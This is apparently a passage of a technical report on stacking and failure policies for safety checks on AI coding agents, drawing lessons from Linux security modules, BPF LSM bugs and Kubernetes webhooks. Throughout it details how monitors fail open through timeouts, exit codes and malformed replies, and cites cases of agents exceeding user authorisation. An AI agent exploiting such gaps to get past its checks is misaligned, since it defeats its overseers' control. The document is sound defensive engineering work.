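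Another approach is to let a second opinion overturn a denial. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first quickly decides whether to block an action and errs towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about only the flagged actions and can clear them. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

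The second stage is designed to break the strictest-wins rule, since its approval cancels the first stage's denial. Added checks can still only tighten enforcement as long as the host treats both stages as one check and combines only their final verdict with the others. If an outsider's check could serve as the second stage, it could loosen enforcement. The gain in accuracy also matters when checks are stacked, because twenty independent checks that each wrongly blocked 0.4% of good actions would together block 7.7% of them, less than half the figure for checks at 1%.

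Anthropic also tries to make each false block less disruptive. When the classifier denies an action, the model receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the block, so a mistaken denial usually leads to just one retry. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user, or stops if no user is present. These limits suit a single accurate classifier better than a large stack. If they applied to twenty stacked checks that together blocked 18.2% of good actions, the agent would reach its twentieth false denial after about 110 actions on average. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000.

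A host can also have added checks return "ask" instead of "deny", so that a person decides whether a disputed action goes ahead. Claude Code labels the resulting prompt with the source of the check, such as a plugin's name. A false alarm then causes a brief interruption instead of a block, but the user has to notice when the check is right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

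The same article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the decline within sessions suggests that a host cannot add "ask" checks freely. Twenty checks that each raised a false question on 1% of good actions would interrupt the user on nearly one in five of those actions, and the user would probably pay less attention to a question about a dangerous one.

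Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This difference is consistent with people giving more thought to a few substantial questions than to many small ones. However, the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance, because a person may reject a plan for being poor work.

Anthropic's more recent design divides denials by whether the user can override them. The classifier can allow many risky actions if the user has clearly asked for them. It is meant never to approve actions in a "hard deny" category, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside service, and organisations can add rules to that category. To go ahead anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A host that accepts outside checks could likewise have to decide, for each check, whether the user may override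 its denial.

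## What did Linux learn from stacking several security modules?

Linux has combined refusals from independent security checks for more than twenty years. Its framework for this, Linux Security Modules (LSM), places hooks inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. At most hooks, a module can only refuse an operation that the kernel would otherwise permit. Combining these refusals was relatively easy, but developers spent many more years on the data that modules share and on answers more complicated than yes or no. From 2020 to 2024, an added check could also crash the machine by returning the wrong number.

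### Why most hooks can only refuse

In March 2001 the US National Security Agency presented SELinux, its access-control system for Linux, to the kernel's developers. Other groups had built rival systems, and each maintained its own modified kernel. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance in the kernel's documentation, recounts that Linus Torvalds responded by describing a framework he would consider for the main kernel. It would have hooks where modules could control operations, and fields in the kernel's data structures where modules could keep records. The company WireX started the project, several security groups joined, and the framework entered the main kernel in December 2003.

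The developers had to decide how much power a hook should give a module. A restrictive hook lets the module only refuse requests, a permissive hook lets it grant requests the kernel was about to deny, and an authoritative hook lets it override the kernel's decision either way. LinuxSecurity's *USENIX Summary*, a report on an early discussion, describes the permissive approach as more flexible but far harder to get right.

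Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, chose restrictive hooks for almost everything to keep the design simple. The kernel abandons many requests as soon as it meets an error, which can happen at many points. A module that could overturn those refusals would have needed a hook at each of them. With restrictive hooks, the kernel calls a module only when it would otherwise grant the request.

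Capabilities are the exception. They divide the administrator's powers into separate privileges, such as reading any file regardless of its owner. A capability has to grant access that ordinary file permissions deny, so Wright and colleagues allowed permissive hooks, but only where the kernel already looked for a capability. Even there, one module can't grant what another refuses. The capabilities module always runs first, and if it finds that a process lacks a privilege, no later module can supply it.

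The developers also considered checking requests at the system-call boundary, where a program hands its request to the kernel. This would have required fewer changes to the kernel, but according to *The Loadable Security Module* (Wright, 2002), it would have been much slower and open to race conditions. For example, a program could change a file name in its own memory after the check had read it but before the kernel used it. Hooks deeper in the kernel avoid this because they run after the kernel has found the actual file.

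### One file-open call

Suppose a program running under Ana's account tries to open a salary file. Three security modules are active, in this order: Landlock, which lets programs restrict themselves; AppArmor, which holds an administrator's list of the files each program may use; and BPF LSM, which runs small programs that an administrator has attached. The Linux 6.12 kernel source code shows how their decisions combine.

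1. The kernel applies the ordinary permission test, comparing Ana's account with the file's owner and permission settings. If the test fails and no capability overrides it, the call ends here, before the kernel reaches the hook for opening files.
2. The test succeeds, and the kernel reaches that hook. The result starts at the hook's default value, which is 0 and means "no objection".
3. The kernel calls Landlock. The program has not restricted itself, so Landlock returns 0.
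4. The kernel calls AppArmor. The salary file isn't on the program's list, so AppArmor returns a negative number that stands for "permission denied".
5. This differs from the default, so the kernel stops calling modules and returns the error to the program. BPF LSM never runs at this hook.

When each module can only refuse or return "no objection", stopping at the first refusal gives the same decision as running every module and applying the strictest result. The order still affects which requests reach each module. A BPF program that counted attempts to open the salary file would not count this one, because AppArmor had already refused it. Administrators can set the order when they build or start the kernel, though a few modules have fixed places at the beginning or end.

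The kernel stops calling modules at the first answer that differs from the default, even if that answer is not a refusal. A malformed answer from one module therefore prevents later modules from refusing. The outcome then depends on how the calling code interprets that answer.

### Why stacking took so long

The early framework gave each process, file or other object a single security field. If SELinux stored its record there, AppArmor had nowhere to put its own. Kernel 6.12 solves this by having each module declare at startup how much space it needs on each kind of object. If one module needs 24 bytes per file and the next needs 16, the kernel reserves 40 bytes and places the second module's record at byte 24. This prevents accidental collisions, but it can't stop a malicious module from changing another's records, since all modules run inside the kernel with full access to its memory.

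Labels were harder to share. SELinux and a similar module called Smack attach security labels to processes and files, but other parts of the kernel were written for one label per object, which they referred to by a single number. Smalley and colleagues note that a network packet's security data is still only a 32-bit integer, which the modules have to translate into real attributes. If two modules both label packets, they need a way to share that number.

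Newer kernels have a partial solution. *Linux Security Module Development*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a record that holds data from the security modules and exists alongside the old single number. When kernel code needs a label as text, it can specify which module should supply it. Otherwise, the label comes from the first module that can supply one.

For some hooks, modules also need more choices than "refuse" and "no objection". When an administrator mounts a disk, for instance, a module can use a mount option itself, leave it for other modules or reject it. The kernel can't stop at the first module that uses the option, because another might still reject it, so this hook has its own rule for combining the modules' responses.

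Another such hook determines whether a process may use memory that the kernel reserves for administrators. Any module can refuse this access. The Linux 6.12 source code documents the hook's return values inconsistently. According to the description above the function, a positive number means "yes", but according to a comment inside it, 0 does. The code treats any number that isn't negative as "yes". A module author who relied on the description could therefore return 0 to refuse access, and the kernel would grant it.

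Developers worked through these problems bit by bit. In 2015 they replaced the framework's single set of module functions with a list of functions for each hook, which let small modules run alongside a large one. In November 2022 Paul Moore, who maintains the framework, still listed the remaining stacking changes among the work he wanted to finish before improving the hooks.

Kernel 6.12 lets administrators combine up to a fixed number of modules, but only one of them can be "exclusive". SELinux, AppArmor and Smack are all exclusive, so an administrator can run AppArmor with Landlock and BPF LSM, but not with SELinux. If the configuration names both AppArmor and SELinux, the kernel keeps whichever comes first and disables the other, and it reports the reason only if someone has turned on debugging messages. To discover the omission, an administrator has to check the list of active modules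 on the running system. Smalley and colleagues call this arrangement a "close approximation" of general stacking.

### Attaching programs while the kernel runs

All these modules are part of the kernel, so other developers review them before release. Developers must also document what a new module is meant to protect against. BPF LSM, added in kernel 5.7 in 2020, opened the same hooks to code that kernel developers haven't reviewed.

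BPF LSM runs eBPF programs, small programs that the kernel analyses before loading. Borkmann's *Merge branch 'bpf-lsm'* includes the case that KP Singh of Google made for it. Google used custom kernel modules to collect security data from its machines so that it could detect and block attacks. Linux's standard tools for recording events were separate from its tools for blocking them, so acting on a new kind of evidence meant changing several parts of the kernel. With BPF LSM, an administrator can write one program that both records and blocks events, attach it to a running machine and detach it later. Google had already begun using BPF LSM on its Linux workstations.

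The documentation's example is a program that prevents a process from changing the access rights on its heap, the memory where it keeps working data. The program checks whether the address of the memory is within the heap's boundaries, and returns an error number if it is. The program can read the kernel's records but can't write to them.

BPF LSM is the part of Linux that most resembles an AI monitor with added checks, because outsiders supply the code. However, only an administrator may load a program. The host's safety depends on an analysis done at load time, and for the first four years that analysis did not check most programs' return values.

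### A number that callers misread

Sassu (2022) warned in *security*, a set of proposed kernel changes, that BPF LSM let outside programs return any number. By convention, most hooks return 0 for success or a negative error number. Reviewers had enforced this convention for modules in the kernel, but BPF LSM did not check it.

The clearest failure occurs at a hook called file_alloc_security, where modules prepare their own data about a file that a program is opening. The code that opens files returns a single value, which is either the memory address of a file record or an error number. The calling code treats values corresponding to −1 to −4095 as errors and everything else as an address. If a BPF program returns 1, the calling code treats 1 as the address of a file record, and the kernel crashes when it tries to use that record (Xu, 2024, *bpf, lsm*).

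Sassu also pointed out that a normal-looking return value could be wrong. At one hook, 0 means the module has filled in a security attribute for a new file. If a module returns 0 without filling it in, later code can crash when it looks for it.

Sassu had first hoped to fix BPF LSM itself, but found it hard to work out in advance which values a program might return. He therefore proposed checking every value that any module returned and replacing illegal ones with the hook's default. Casey Schaufler, a long-standing LSM developer, objected that this would slow all security processing to solve a problem that only BPF LSM had. Moore also refused to add overhead to every hook for the sake of one module, but was open to labelling the hooks with their legal return values so that the load-time analysis could use them.

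Schaufler also argued that return values were only a small part of the problem. One hook is supposed to return the length of a piece of text and supply the text too. A program that returned a legal length but no text could still cause a failure. Sassu answered two days later that BPF programs can't write to the memory they receive at a hook. This restriction rules out some of the memory errors Schaufler described, but it also means the programs can't supply the text.

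Starovoitov had meanwhile suggested changing some of the dozen or so hooks with unusual return values and blocking BPF programs from using the rest. Singh agreed. Schaufler warned that changing hooks would require approval from the developers of the file, audit and networking code, and that some of the dangerous hooks were essential for certain kinds of policy. Moore did not want to start those changes until the stacking work was finished.

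Sassu's last message in the discussion, on 30 November 2022, shows why load-time analysis was not yet ready. One test program could return only 0 or −13, the error code for "permission denied". The compiled program computed this value as the bitwise AND of −13 and either 0 or −1. The analysis lost track of the possible range at that step because, according to a comment in its code, nobody had time to handle it. It concluded that the result might be positive, so a strict check would have rejected a correct program.

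The problem came up again in March 2024, when Xu, an engineer at Huawei, reported the crash and proposed checking programs' return values at load time. The hook had never returned a positive number before BPF LSM, so Xu thought it more reasonable to constrain the programs than to change the code that called the hook. Fomichev (2024), in *Fix kernel panic caused by bpf lsm return value*, remembered a similar proposal but not why the developers hadn't accepted it.

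The developers merged a fix that July. Starovoitov, in *Merge branch 'add-bpf-lsm-return-value-range-check-bpf-part'*, lists its parts:

- The kernel refuses to load a program unless its answer is certain to be legal for its hook. At most hooks that means a number from −4095 to 0, and at three it means 0 or 1.
- Eleven hooks with more complicated answers are closed to BPF programs, including the one that has to supply text.
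- A program can hand over to another only if both are for the same hook. Otherwise a program that was safe at one hook could supply an illegal answer at another.
- Shung-Hsi Yu improved the analysis of bitwise operations, so the kernel can now recognise programs like Sassu's as safe.

The fix adds almost no overhead to running a hook, because the kernel does the analysis once, when it loads the program. The fix came twenty months after Sassu's report, and many machines never received it. Debian's *CVE-2024-47703*, a record of the flaw, lists the older kernels 6.6, 6.1 and 5.10 as still needing it. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-47703* gives the status "Will not fix" for versions 8 and 9 of its enterprise system. The restriction on who can load programs may explain the lack of urgency. An administrator can already crash the machine in other ways, so the main danger was that a careless mistake would crash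 it. The flaw would be more serious in a host that let less trusted people add checks.

### Programs that restrict themselves

Linux also has two mechanisms that let an ordinary program give up access before it does something risky, without needing an administrator. For instance, a PDF viewer can give up access before it opens a file from a stranger, which limits what an attacker can do if they use the file to take over the viewer.

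A program can restrict its system calls by giving the kernel a seccomp filter, which the kernel runs on each later call. The filter's result can range from allowing the call, to returning an error, to killing the process. If a program adds several filters, the kernel runs them all, even after one rejects the call, and applies the strictest result according to a fixed ranking. Modern kernels kill the process if they don't recognise a result, so a malformed result can't loosen enforcement.

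A seccomp filter receives the system call's number and raw arguments. If an argument is the memory address of a file name, the filter can't read the name stored there. This avoids the race that Wright described, but it also prevents seccomp from allowing access to one file and denying access to another.

Landlock, which joined the kernel in 2021, can make that distinction because it uses LSM hooks. A program lists the kinds of access to restrict, such as reading and writing, and the folders where it will still need them. Landlock then denies those kinds of access everywhere else. Each time the program does this, it adds a layer, up to a limit of sixteen. An action must satisfy every layer that restricts that kind of access.

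Suppose the first layer allows reading and writing in Ana's project folder. The program then adds a second layer that controls both kinds of access but allows only reading, in the project and salary folders. The program can now read the project folder but can't write to it, and it still can't open the salary file because the first layer doesn't allow that. Although each layer contains permissions, a new layer can only remove access because the older layers still apply.

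A program can't remove a seccomp filter or a Landlock layer from itself, and any program it starts inherits them. If the viewer could lift its own restrictions, an attacker who had taken it over could do the same. The restrictions disappear when the processes under them end, so a mistaken restriction doesn't affect the machine permanently. The viewer can generally keep using files it opened before adding a Landlock layer, so it has to restrict itself before it handles anything dangerous.

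One way a filter could increase an attacker's power is by blocking a system call while reporting success. Some programs start with administrator privileges and soon use a system call to give them up. If a malicious filter blocked that call and reported success, the program would continue as if it had dropped its privileges while still holding them. Before an ordinary process can add a filter, Linux therefore requires it to give up the ability to gain privileges through programs it starts. Even a check that can only block actions can do harm if it blocks an action that would have made the system safer and misreports the result.

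### What carries over to AI monitors

Linux runs its ordinary permission test before it calls the modules, while Claude Code runs outside checks before its own deny rules. With the Linux order, the security vendor in the invoice example would never see a payment that the company's base checks had already refused. The company would disclose less data and would not wait for the vendor's verdict on those payments. But the vendor would miss failed attempts that might reveal an attack in progress.

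The years of work on stacking suggest that checks are hard to combine when they do more than return a verdict. Kernel developers found no general rule for combining complicated answers, so they wrote special rules for individual hooks and then closed eleven hooks to outside programs. AI hosts already let checks rewrite a tool call or add text for the model, and they differ in what they do when several checks rewrite the same call. An AI host can avoid much of this difficulty by giving outsiders only hooks that return a plain verdict, but then the security vendor could not repair an email by deleting a suspicious address.

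The return-value flaw also closely resembles a problem with AI coding tools. The number 1 is a legal answer at three of the hooks open to BPF programs and illegal at most of the rest, just as "ask" works in Claude Code but not in Codex. In both cases, a sensible check can fail because the host interprets its answer differently than the check's author intended. Once Linux accepted outside programs, experts could no longer keep up with reviewing each check, so the kernel had to enforce the list of legal answers itself.

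The permanent layers of seccomp and Landlock suit an agent that is about to read untrusted material. Progent's policies are similar in that they can only become narrower during a run. The restriction has to be outside the agent's control, and it should end with the session so that a mistake doesn't last.

The comparison is weaker for what hooks can detect. Singh argued for LSM hooks partly because every way of starting a program triggers them, including ways developers add later. A hook that runs before an agent's tool call often receives only a line of text, and the same deletion can be written in many ways. In this respect it resembles the system-call boundary that the LSM designers rejected.

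Kernel hooks also have to return quickly, and at some of them a module may not pause at all because other parts of the kernel are waiting. A check there can't call a language model or ask a person, so LSM offers little guidance on slow or fallible checks, or on how many questions a user will tolerate.

Most programs respond to a refusal in a way their developers wrote in advance, such as showing an error message. An AI agent can read the reason for a refusal and try another way to reach the same goal. Linux can refuse an operation and leave the program to handle the error, but an AI monitor has to be designed on the assumption that the next attempt will look different.

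## What should happen when a check crashes, hangs or returns nonsense?

When a check gives no usable verdict, the host can fail open, which lets the action through unless another check blocks it, or fail closed, which blocks the action. Failing open loses the check's protection, while failing closed can stop all work. Claude Code and Cursor mostly fail open unless the owner changes a setting. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, fails closed by default, and broken checks have locked up several users' systems. The better choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action, which other checks remain, and whether an attacker can cause the failure.

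### How a verdict goes missing

A host can usually detect four kinds of failure:

- The check never starts, perhaps because its settings entry gives the wrong file path or the vendor's server is unreachable.
- The check crashes, as the cap check does when an invoice has no amount on it.
- The check times out, meaning that it is still running when the host stops waiting. Unless a host has proved in advance that a check will finish, it needs a time limit that it enforces from outside the check's code.
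- The check returns malformed output, such as a plain sentence where the host expects structured data.

A host can't detect a failure that the check itself hides. Programmers often write code that catches an error and returns a default answer. If that default is "allow" or "no opinion", the host receives a valid reply, so it never applies its failure policy.

The host can also mishandle a check's verdict. According to the documentation for agent-hooks-bridge, an adapter for coding agents' hooks, Cursor versions before 2.4.21 prompted the user when a check returned "ask". Later releases of version 2 silently blocked the action, and version 3 silently ran it, at least up to 3.2.16, the last version tested. Updating Cursor could therefore make an unchanged check go from failing closed to failing open. The adapter now turns "ask" into "deny" on all the affected versions.

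### What remains when an added check fails open

Under the strictest-wins rule, a missing verdict leaves the combined verdict at *B*, the result of the other checks. Failing open therefore leaves the company with the same protection it had before it added the check. If the payments vendor's server goes down, the base check still denies payments to unlisted accounts, and the company loses only the spending cap.

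The loss is greater if the company relaxed its own rules because it had the cap. Suppose a manager used to approve every payment above $1,000, and the company dropped this step after adding the vendor's check. During an outage, the assistant could pay a listed supplier any amount without anyone's approval. Enforcement would then be weaker than before the vendor arrived. The company, not the vendor's check, would have caused this by replacing a base check with a service that can fail.

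Users of Claude Code can make the same mistake by turning on the mode that skips nearly all permission prompts and relying on one script to stop dangerous commands. If the script fails open, few prompts remain to catch those commands.

A base check that fails open is worse, because *B* itself then has no verdict. Claude Code and Cursor apply the same default to a script whether the company or an outsider wrote it. This is another reason to follow Anthropic's advice to put hard rules in Claude Code's permission settings, which do not depend on a separate program starting and finishing.

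### Claude Code's defaults

When a command handler ends, it returns a number called an exit code. Claude Code treats 0 as success and applies any verdict the handler printed, and it treats 2 as a block. According to Anthropic, any other code is normally a "non-blocking error", so the user sees an error notice and the call continues to the normal permission flow. This can mislead developers, because 1 is the conventional Unix code for failure, but a script that exits with 1 to refuse a command, without printing a valid verdict, does not block it.

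A mistyped file path has a similar effect. The shell can't find the script and returns an error, usually code 127, and every command the script should have checked continues without that check. Anthropic tells developers to watch for the error notice the first time a new check runs.

A check that runs on a web server can also let a call through by mistake. Its developer might naturally refuse the call with the status code 403, which means "forbidden", but Claude Code treats any status outside the 200s as a non-blocking error and lets the call continue. To deny the call, the server has to return a status in the 200s and put the denial in the body of its reply.

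Claude Code gives most command, HTTP and MCP tool hooks 600 seconds to answer by default. When a hook runs out of time before a tool call, Claude Code cancels it, discards its output and sends the call on to the normal permission flow. The user may therefore wait ten minutes and still not get the check's protection. Anthropic warns, "Don't count on a stalled hook to act as a gate." Owners can set a shorter limit for each check, but if the limit is too short, Claude Code discards correct verdicts that arrive late. The default is 30 seconds for checks that run when a user submits a prompt, because a stuck one stalls the whole session.

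Anthropic made a different choice for callbacks, the functions that developers register when they build an application with its Agent SDK. A callback that times out before a tool call blocks the call. Anthropic documents that a callback that crashes or returns nothing fails open by default, meaning the call continues. Callbacks that review a user's prompt also block on a timeout because, Anthropic explains, such a callback may be "a policy gate that must not fail open". That reasoning applies equally to crashes and to command handlers.

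Until version 2.1.210, Claude Code reported a timed-out callback to the model as a refusal by the user, so unattended sessions stopped and waited for input. It now reports that the check did not respond in time, and the model continues its turn.

Anthropic added a Claude Code setting called `onFailure` that lets owners choose what happens when a check fails. Its release notes date the setting to 8 October 2026 for command and HTTP handlers and to 3 November for callbacks. With the value "block", Claude Code blocks the call if the check can't start, times out, returns an HTTP error or prints output that fails validation. An exit code other than 0 or 2 also blocks the call, even if the handler printed "allow". A separate change on 14 October made plugin functions fail closed when Claude Code can't pass them an action or can't receive their answer.

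The setting still leaves gaps:

- Plain text does not count as a failure. If the user's shell prints a greeting before the check's structured denial, Claude Code reads the whole output as plain text and ignores the denial.
- A check may start a background process and end before that process reaches a verdict. If the denial arrives after Claude Code has stopped reading, it has no effect. Claude Code is stricter with approvals, and blocks the call if a check prints "allow" and leaves a background process connected to its output.
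- The setting covers command handlers, HTTP handlers and callbacks, but not MCP tool handlers. If the MCP server isn't connected, the call continues.

On Windows, the default response to a failed check can depend on whether Git for Windows is installed. Claude Code normally runs a command handler through Git Bash, which comes with Git for Windows. Without Git Bash, it uses PowerShell, and a check that fails before a tool call can then block the call. If the user later installs Git for Windows, the same check may start to fail open, even though nobody has changed the settings. Anthropic advises owners to set `onFailure` explicitly to keep the behaviour the same.

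Checks that prompt a model can fail in a way that no such setting detects. On 8 October, Anthropic also fixed a fault that made prompt and agent handlers allow what they should have blocked when they were written as instructions, such as "Block commands that…". Their answers had the right format, so Claude Code had no indication that they were wrong.

### Cursor's defaults and what its users found

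Cursor also treats exit code 2 as a block and lets the action proceed after any other failure. Its `failClosed` option makes a crash, a timeout or invalid output block the action instead. Cursor recommends it for security-critical checks on MCP tools.

The table shows what happens by default to a tool call when a check fails. "Continues" means the failed check doesn't block the call, although in Claude Code the normal permission flow still applies.

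| Type of check | Crash or error | Timeout | Unreadable reply | Setting that makes failures block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command or HTTP | Continues | Continues | Continues | `onFailure` |
| Claude Code, MCP tool | Continues | Continues | Continues | None documented |
| Claude Code, Agent SDK callback | Continues | Blocked | Continues | `onFailure` |
| Cursor, command | Continues | Continues | Continues | `failClosed` |

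Reports on Cursor's public forum in 2026 describe failures in both directions. *beforeShellExecution hook* describes a check that a user wrote to stop the agent from publishing code. When the check refused a command, it copied the command's text into its explanation without escaping quotation marks and line breaks. Some commands therefore made the reply invalid, and Cursor ran them without warning. A Cursor staff member agreed that failing open was "the wrong default" for security checks and endorsed the user's fix, building the reply with a tool that escapes special characters.

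The command being judged caused this failure, whereas a server outage at a security vendor is unrelated to which email is waiting to be checked. An agent's commands can reflect text that an attacker planted, so an attacker may be able to influence whether a fragile check works. That makes failing open, or allowing the command when the check fails, much riskier.

Another fault made a class of checks ineffective on Windows. *On Windows, Cursor's hook stdin JSON payload includes a UTF-8 BOM* reports that the input Cursor sent to checks began with an invisible character that marks the text's encoding. PowerShell added the character when passing the text along. A standard parser rejects such input, so a script that catches the error and returns an empty reply lets every command through. The user who reported the fault first suspected that secondary agents were bypassing the check, then found the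 cause by recording the raw input. Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and noted that an example in Cursor's documentation had the same problem.

Setting `failClosed` does not solve this. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user had turned it on for checks at three hooks that were meant to keep the agent out of another program's folder, but the agent still read the files. The invisible character was missing when the user ran the check by hand, so the check worked and the user concluded that Cursor had never started it. Staff replied that it had been running, but that the script's own error handling returned "allow" when it failed. Cursor had received a valid answer, so `failClosed` did not apply. Once the user changed the script to remove the character, the agent reported that it could not open the folder.

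A check benefits from a fail-closed setting only if it lets its errors reach the host, as Anthropic also advises for callbacks. The case also shows why owners should test a check through the host as well as by hand. Anthropic suggests testing `onFailure` by leaving the script missing, asking for a harmless command and confirming that Claude Code blocks it.

Failing closed can also block an agent when the check itself is not at fault. *Agent Shell hard-locks* describes a July 2026 case in which an agent could no longer run shell commands, although it could still edit files and use MCP tools. Cursor had failed to start the user's fail-closed check because one of Cursor's internal components was not ready. One window's log contained 163 of these errors. Reloading the window restored access, and the user kept `failClosed` on throughout because "the guard is the point". Cursor later fixed the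 two underlying causes, but it still treats its own failure to start a check as a denial.

The definition of nonsense can also differ between a host and a check's author, or between versions of the same host. *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed* describes checks that returned "null", a standard way to express an empty value. Earlier versions of Cursor treated this as permission to proceed, but by version 3.4.17 Cursor treated it as invalid and blocked the action. Staff confirmed that this was a bug and that "null" should mean the same as no output. The user described Cursor as unusable in the meantime.

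### How dead checks have locked Kubernetes clusters

Kubernetes, which runs software on a cluster of machines, has a longer public record of these problems. A program called the API server handles every request to create, change or delete something in the cluster. Before accepting a request, it can call an admission webhook, a separate service that can reject the request or, if it is a "mutating" webhook, change it. This closely resembles a monitor that calls added checks.

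Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives each webhook a failure policy. "Ignore" lets a request continue after an error or a timeout, while "Fail", the default, rejects it. The time limit is 10 seconds by default and can be set from 1 to 30. Mutating webhooks run one after another, so five that hang could delay a request by 50 seconds. Validating webhooks, which can't change a request, run in parallel.

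Webhooks often run on the cluster they guard, so a fail-closed webhook can prevent its own recovery. The documentation for Gatekeeper, a policy checker for Kubernetes, gives an extreme example in *Failing Closed*. If an administrator deletes every machine in a cluster, Gatekeeper stops running. Gatekeeper must approve any new machine, but it can't run until one has been added.

Similar circular dependencies have caused real outages. In *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*, Egan describes how a misconfigured policy webhook brought down a development cluster shared by many teams while the consultancy Jetstack was upgrading it. According to iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay*, a lesson based on that outage, the webhook was set to "Fail" and applied to a broad range of requests. When the webhook's processes went down, the API server rejected every write, including those needed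 to restore the webhook.

Upgrades can also create circular dependencies. In *kyverno killed my api server. again*, zwindler (2026) describes an upgrade to a version of Kubernetes that stores network address ranges in a new kind of object. When the API server tried to create the first of these objects at startup, a fail-closed webhook belonging to Kyverno, another policy checker, intercepted the request, and the two deadlocked. The deadlock didn't require any change to the webhook's settings or policies.

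A webhook can also fail while it is running. The UK Ministry of Justice's *All users unable create new ingress rules* (2020) describes an update that made one webhook a single point of failure for the rules that route web traffic to applications. A new traffic controller then failed to start because the ministry had reached a limit on its cloud account. The API server could no longer verify the webhook's security certificate and rejected every new rule.

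Kubernetes never sends changes to webhook settings through the webhooks themselves, so an administrator can always remove a dead webhook, although some automated tools may put it back, according to Gatekeeper. The documentation also shows how to let specially authorised users skip a webhook in an emergency. The owner of an AI monitor needs a similar way to remove or skip a broken check, but the agent must not be able to use it.

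Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* also recommends limiting which requests a webhook receives. For example, a webhook should ignore its own processes, and two webhooks should not have to approve each other's processes. Since version 1.37, Kubernetes by default does not call webhooks for certain read-only requests that check identities and permissions, because intercepting them could break a cluster. Gatekeeper warns that finding every critical request in advance is hard. For instance, an ordinary-looking settings object may be the lock that parts of the cluster use to choose a leader.

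For mutating webhooks, Kubernetes recommends failing open and using a separate check to examine the final version of the request. An outage then blocks only requests that would break the rules without the webhook's changes. In the invoice assistant example, the security vendor's check could delete an unexplained blind-copy address from an email. If that check failed, the email would go unchanged to a simpler base check, which would block it only if it contained such an address.

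### Why projects choose different defaults

Gatekeeper and Kyverno do much the same job on the same system, but Gatekeeper fails open by default, while Kyverno fails closed (its *Policy Settings* gives the default as "Fail").

Projects that fail open mostly do so to keep work moving. By default, KEDA, a tool that scales applications up and down, lets users create and update resources while its controller is unavailable, according to its *Admission Webhooks* documentation. A third-party toolkit for Claude Code, described in docs.rs' *claude-cli-sdk 0.5.1*, allows the action after 30 seconds so that a misbehaving check can't block permanently.

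Gatekeeper also regularly audits the cluster for forbidden objects that are already there. This makes failing open more reasonable, because an administrator can usually delete such an object later. Auditing would be less useful for the invoice assistant's payments and emails, which are hard to reverse, than for edits to files with a saved history.

Failing closed means blocking an action unless the check approves it. Anthropic gives this reason for doing so when a session is about to switch to another model: "A hook that doesn't answer hasn't approved the switch." The argument is persuasive for actions that are hard to undo. It is less persuasive when the check covers everything the agent does, because one fault can then block harmless work and perhaps the work needed to fix the check.

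The two arguments conflict less if owners choose a failure policy for each check and limit what the check covers. The invoice company could have the leaked-data check fail closed but run only on outgoing email. An outage at the security vendor would then stop the assistant from sending email without interrupting payments. Claude Code, Cursor and Kubernetes all support this combination.

A host could also ask a person when a check fails, which would raise the combined verdict to at least "ask". The failure settings in Claude Code and Cursor do not offer this choice directly. In Claude Code, a call that continues after a failure may still reach a permission prompt, but only if no allow rule or automatic approval permits it first. Asking works poorly during a long outage because the user would face a prompt for every action the check covers.

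### What outages cost when checks accumulate

Suppose ten checks each return a verdict 99.9% of the time, their outages are independent and all of them fail closed. All ten return a verdict on about 99.0% of actions (0.999¹⁰), so outages alone block about 1%, including good actions that every check would have approved. If each check returned a verdict only 99% of the time, outages would block 9.6% of actions. Good actions would be blocked at the same rate if every check always returned a verdict but each independently denied 1% of them by mistake.

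Failures come in clusters, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to how users experience outages. A check that is down 0.1% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Ten such checks whose outages never overlapped would block work for a little over seven hours a month. Most short tasks would finish normally, but a few would be stuck until a vendor restored its service. Retrying after a few seconds helps with a dropped connection but not with a long outage.

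If all ten checks fail open instead, and their outages are independent, about 1% of actions go ahead with at least one check missing, and fewer than one in 20,000 with two or more missing. But if all ten checks depend on the same cloud service, they may go down together, which makes failing closed less disruptive and failing open more dangerous. A fail-closed host would then block only 0.1% of actions, while a fail-open host would let the same 0.1% through with none of the ten checks working.

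The costs of the two kinds of error also matter. Suppose blocking a genuine payment costs $5 in staff time and paying a fraudulent invoice costs $4,200. While a check is down, failing closed is cheaper if more than about one payment in 840 is a fraud that only this check would have caught. The company could estimate that rate from past invoices if outages happened at random. But if an attacker can crash the check with a carefully written invoice, that estimate will probably be too low, because payments that arrive without a verdict are more likely to be fraudulent.

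## How does a host prove a check harmless before loading it?

A host can rule out many crashes and hangs before a check runs. It can analyse the check's code and load it only if the analysis shows that every possible run is safe, as Linux does with eBPF programs. Or it can accept only checks written in a language too limited to express anything harmful, as Kubernetes does with short admission rules. These methods protect the host from the check, but they don't show that the check's verdicts are right.

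No general method can tell whether a program will finish, so an analysis that never accepts an endless program must also reject some that would have finished. The eBPF verifier, the part of Linux that does this analysis, rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some that are safe.

### What the eBPF verifier examines

Programmers usually write eBPF programs in C or Rust, and a compiler turns them into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that work on eleven registers (slots that each hold one number or memory address) and 512 bytes of scratch memory. The verifier analyses the bytecode when someone asks the kernel to load it. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, a program that passes runs inside the kernel at full speed, without slow checks while it runs. A mistake that the verifier missed could therefore corrupt the kernel's memory or freeze the machine.

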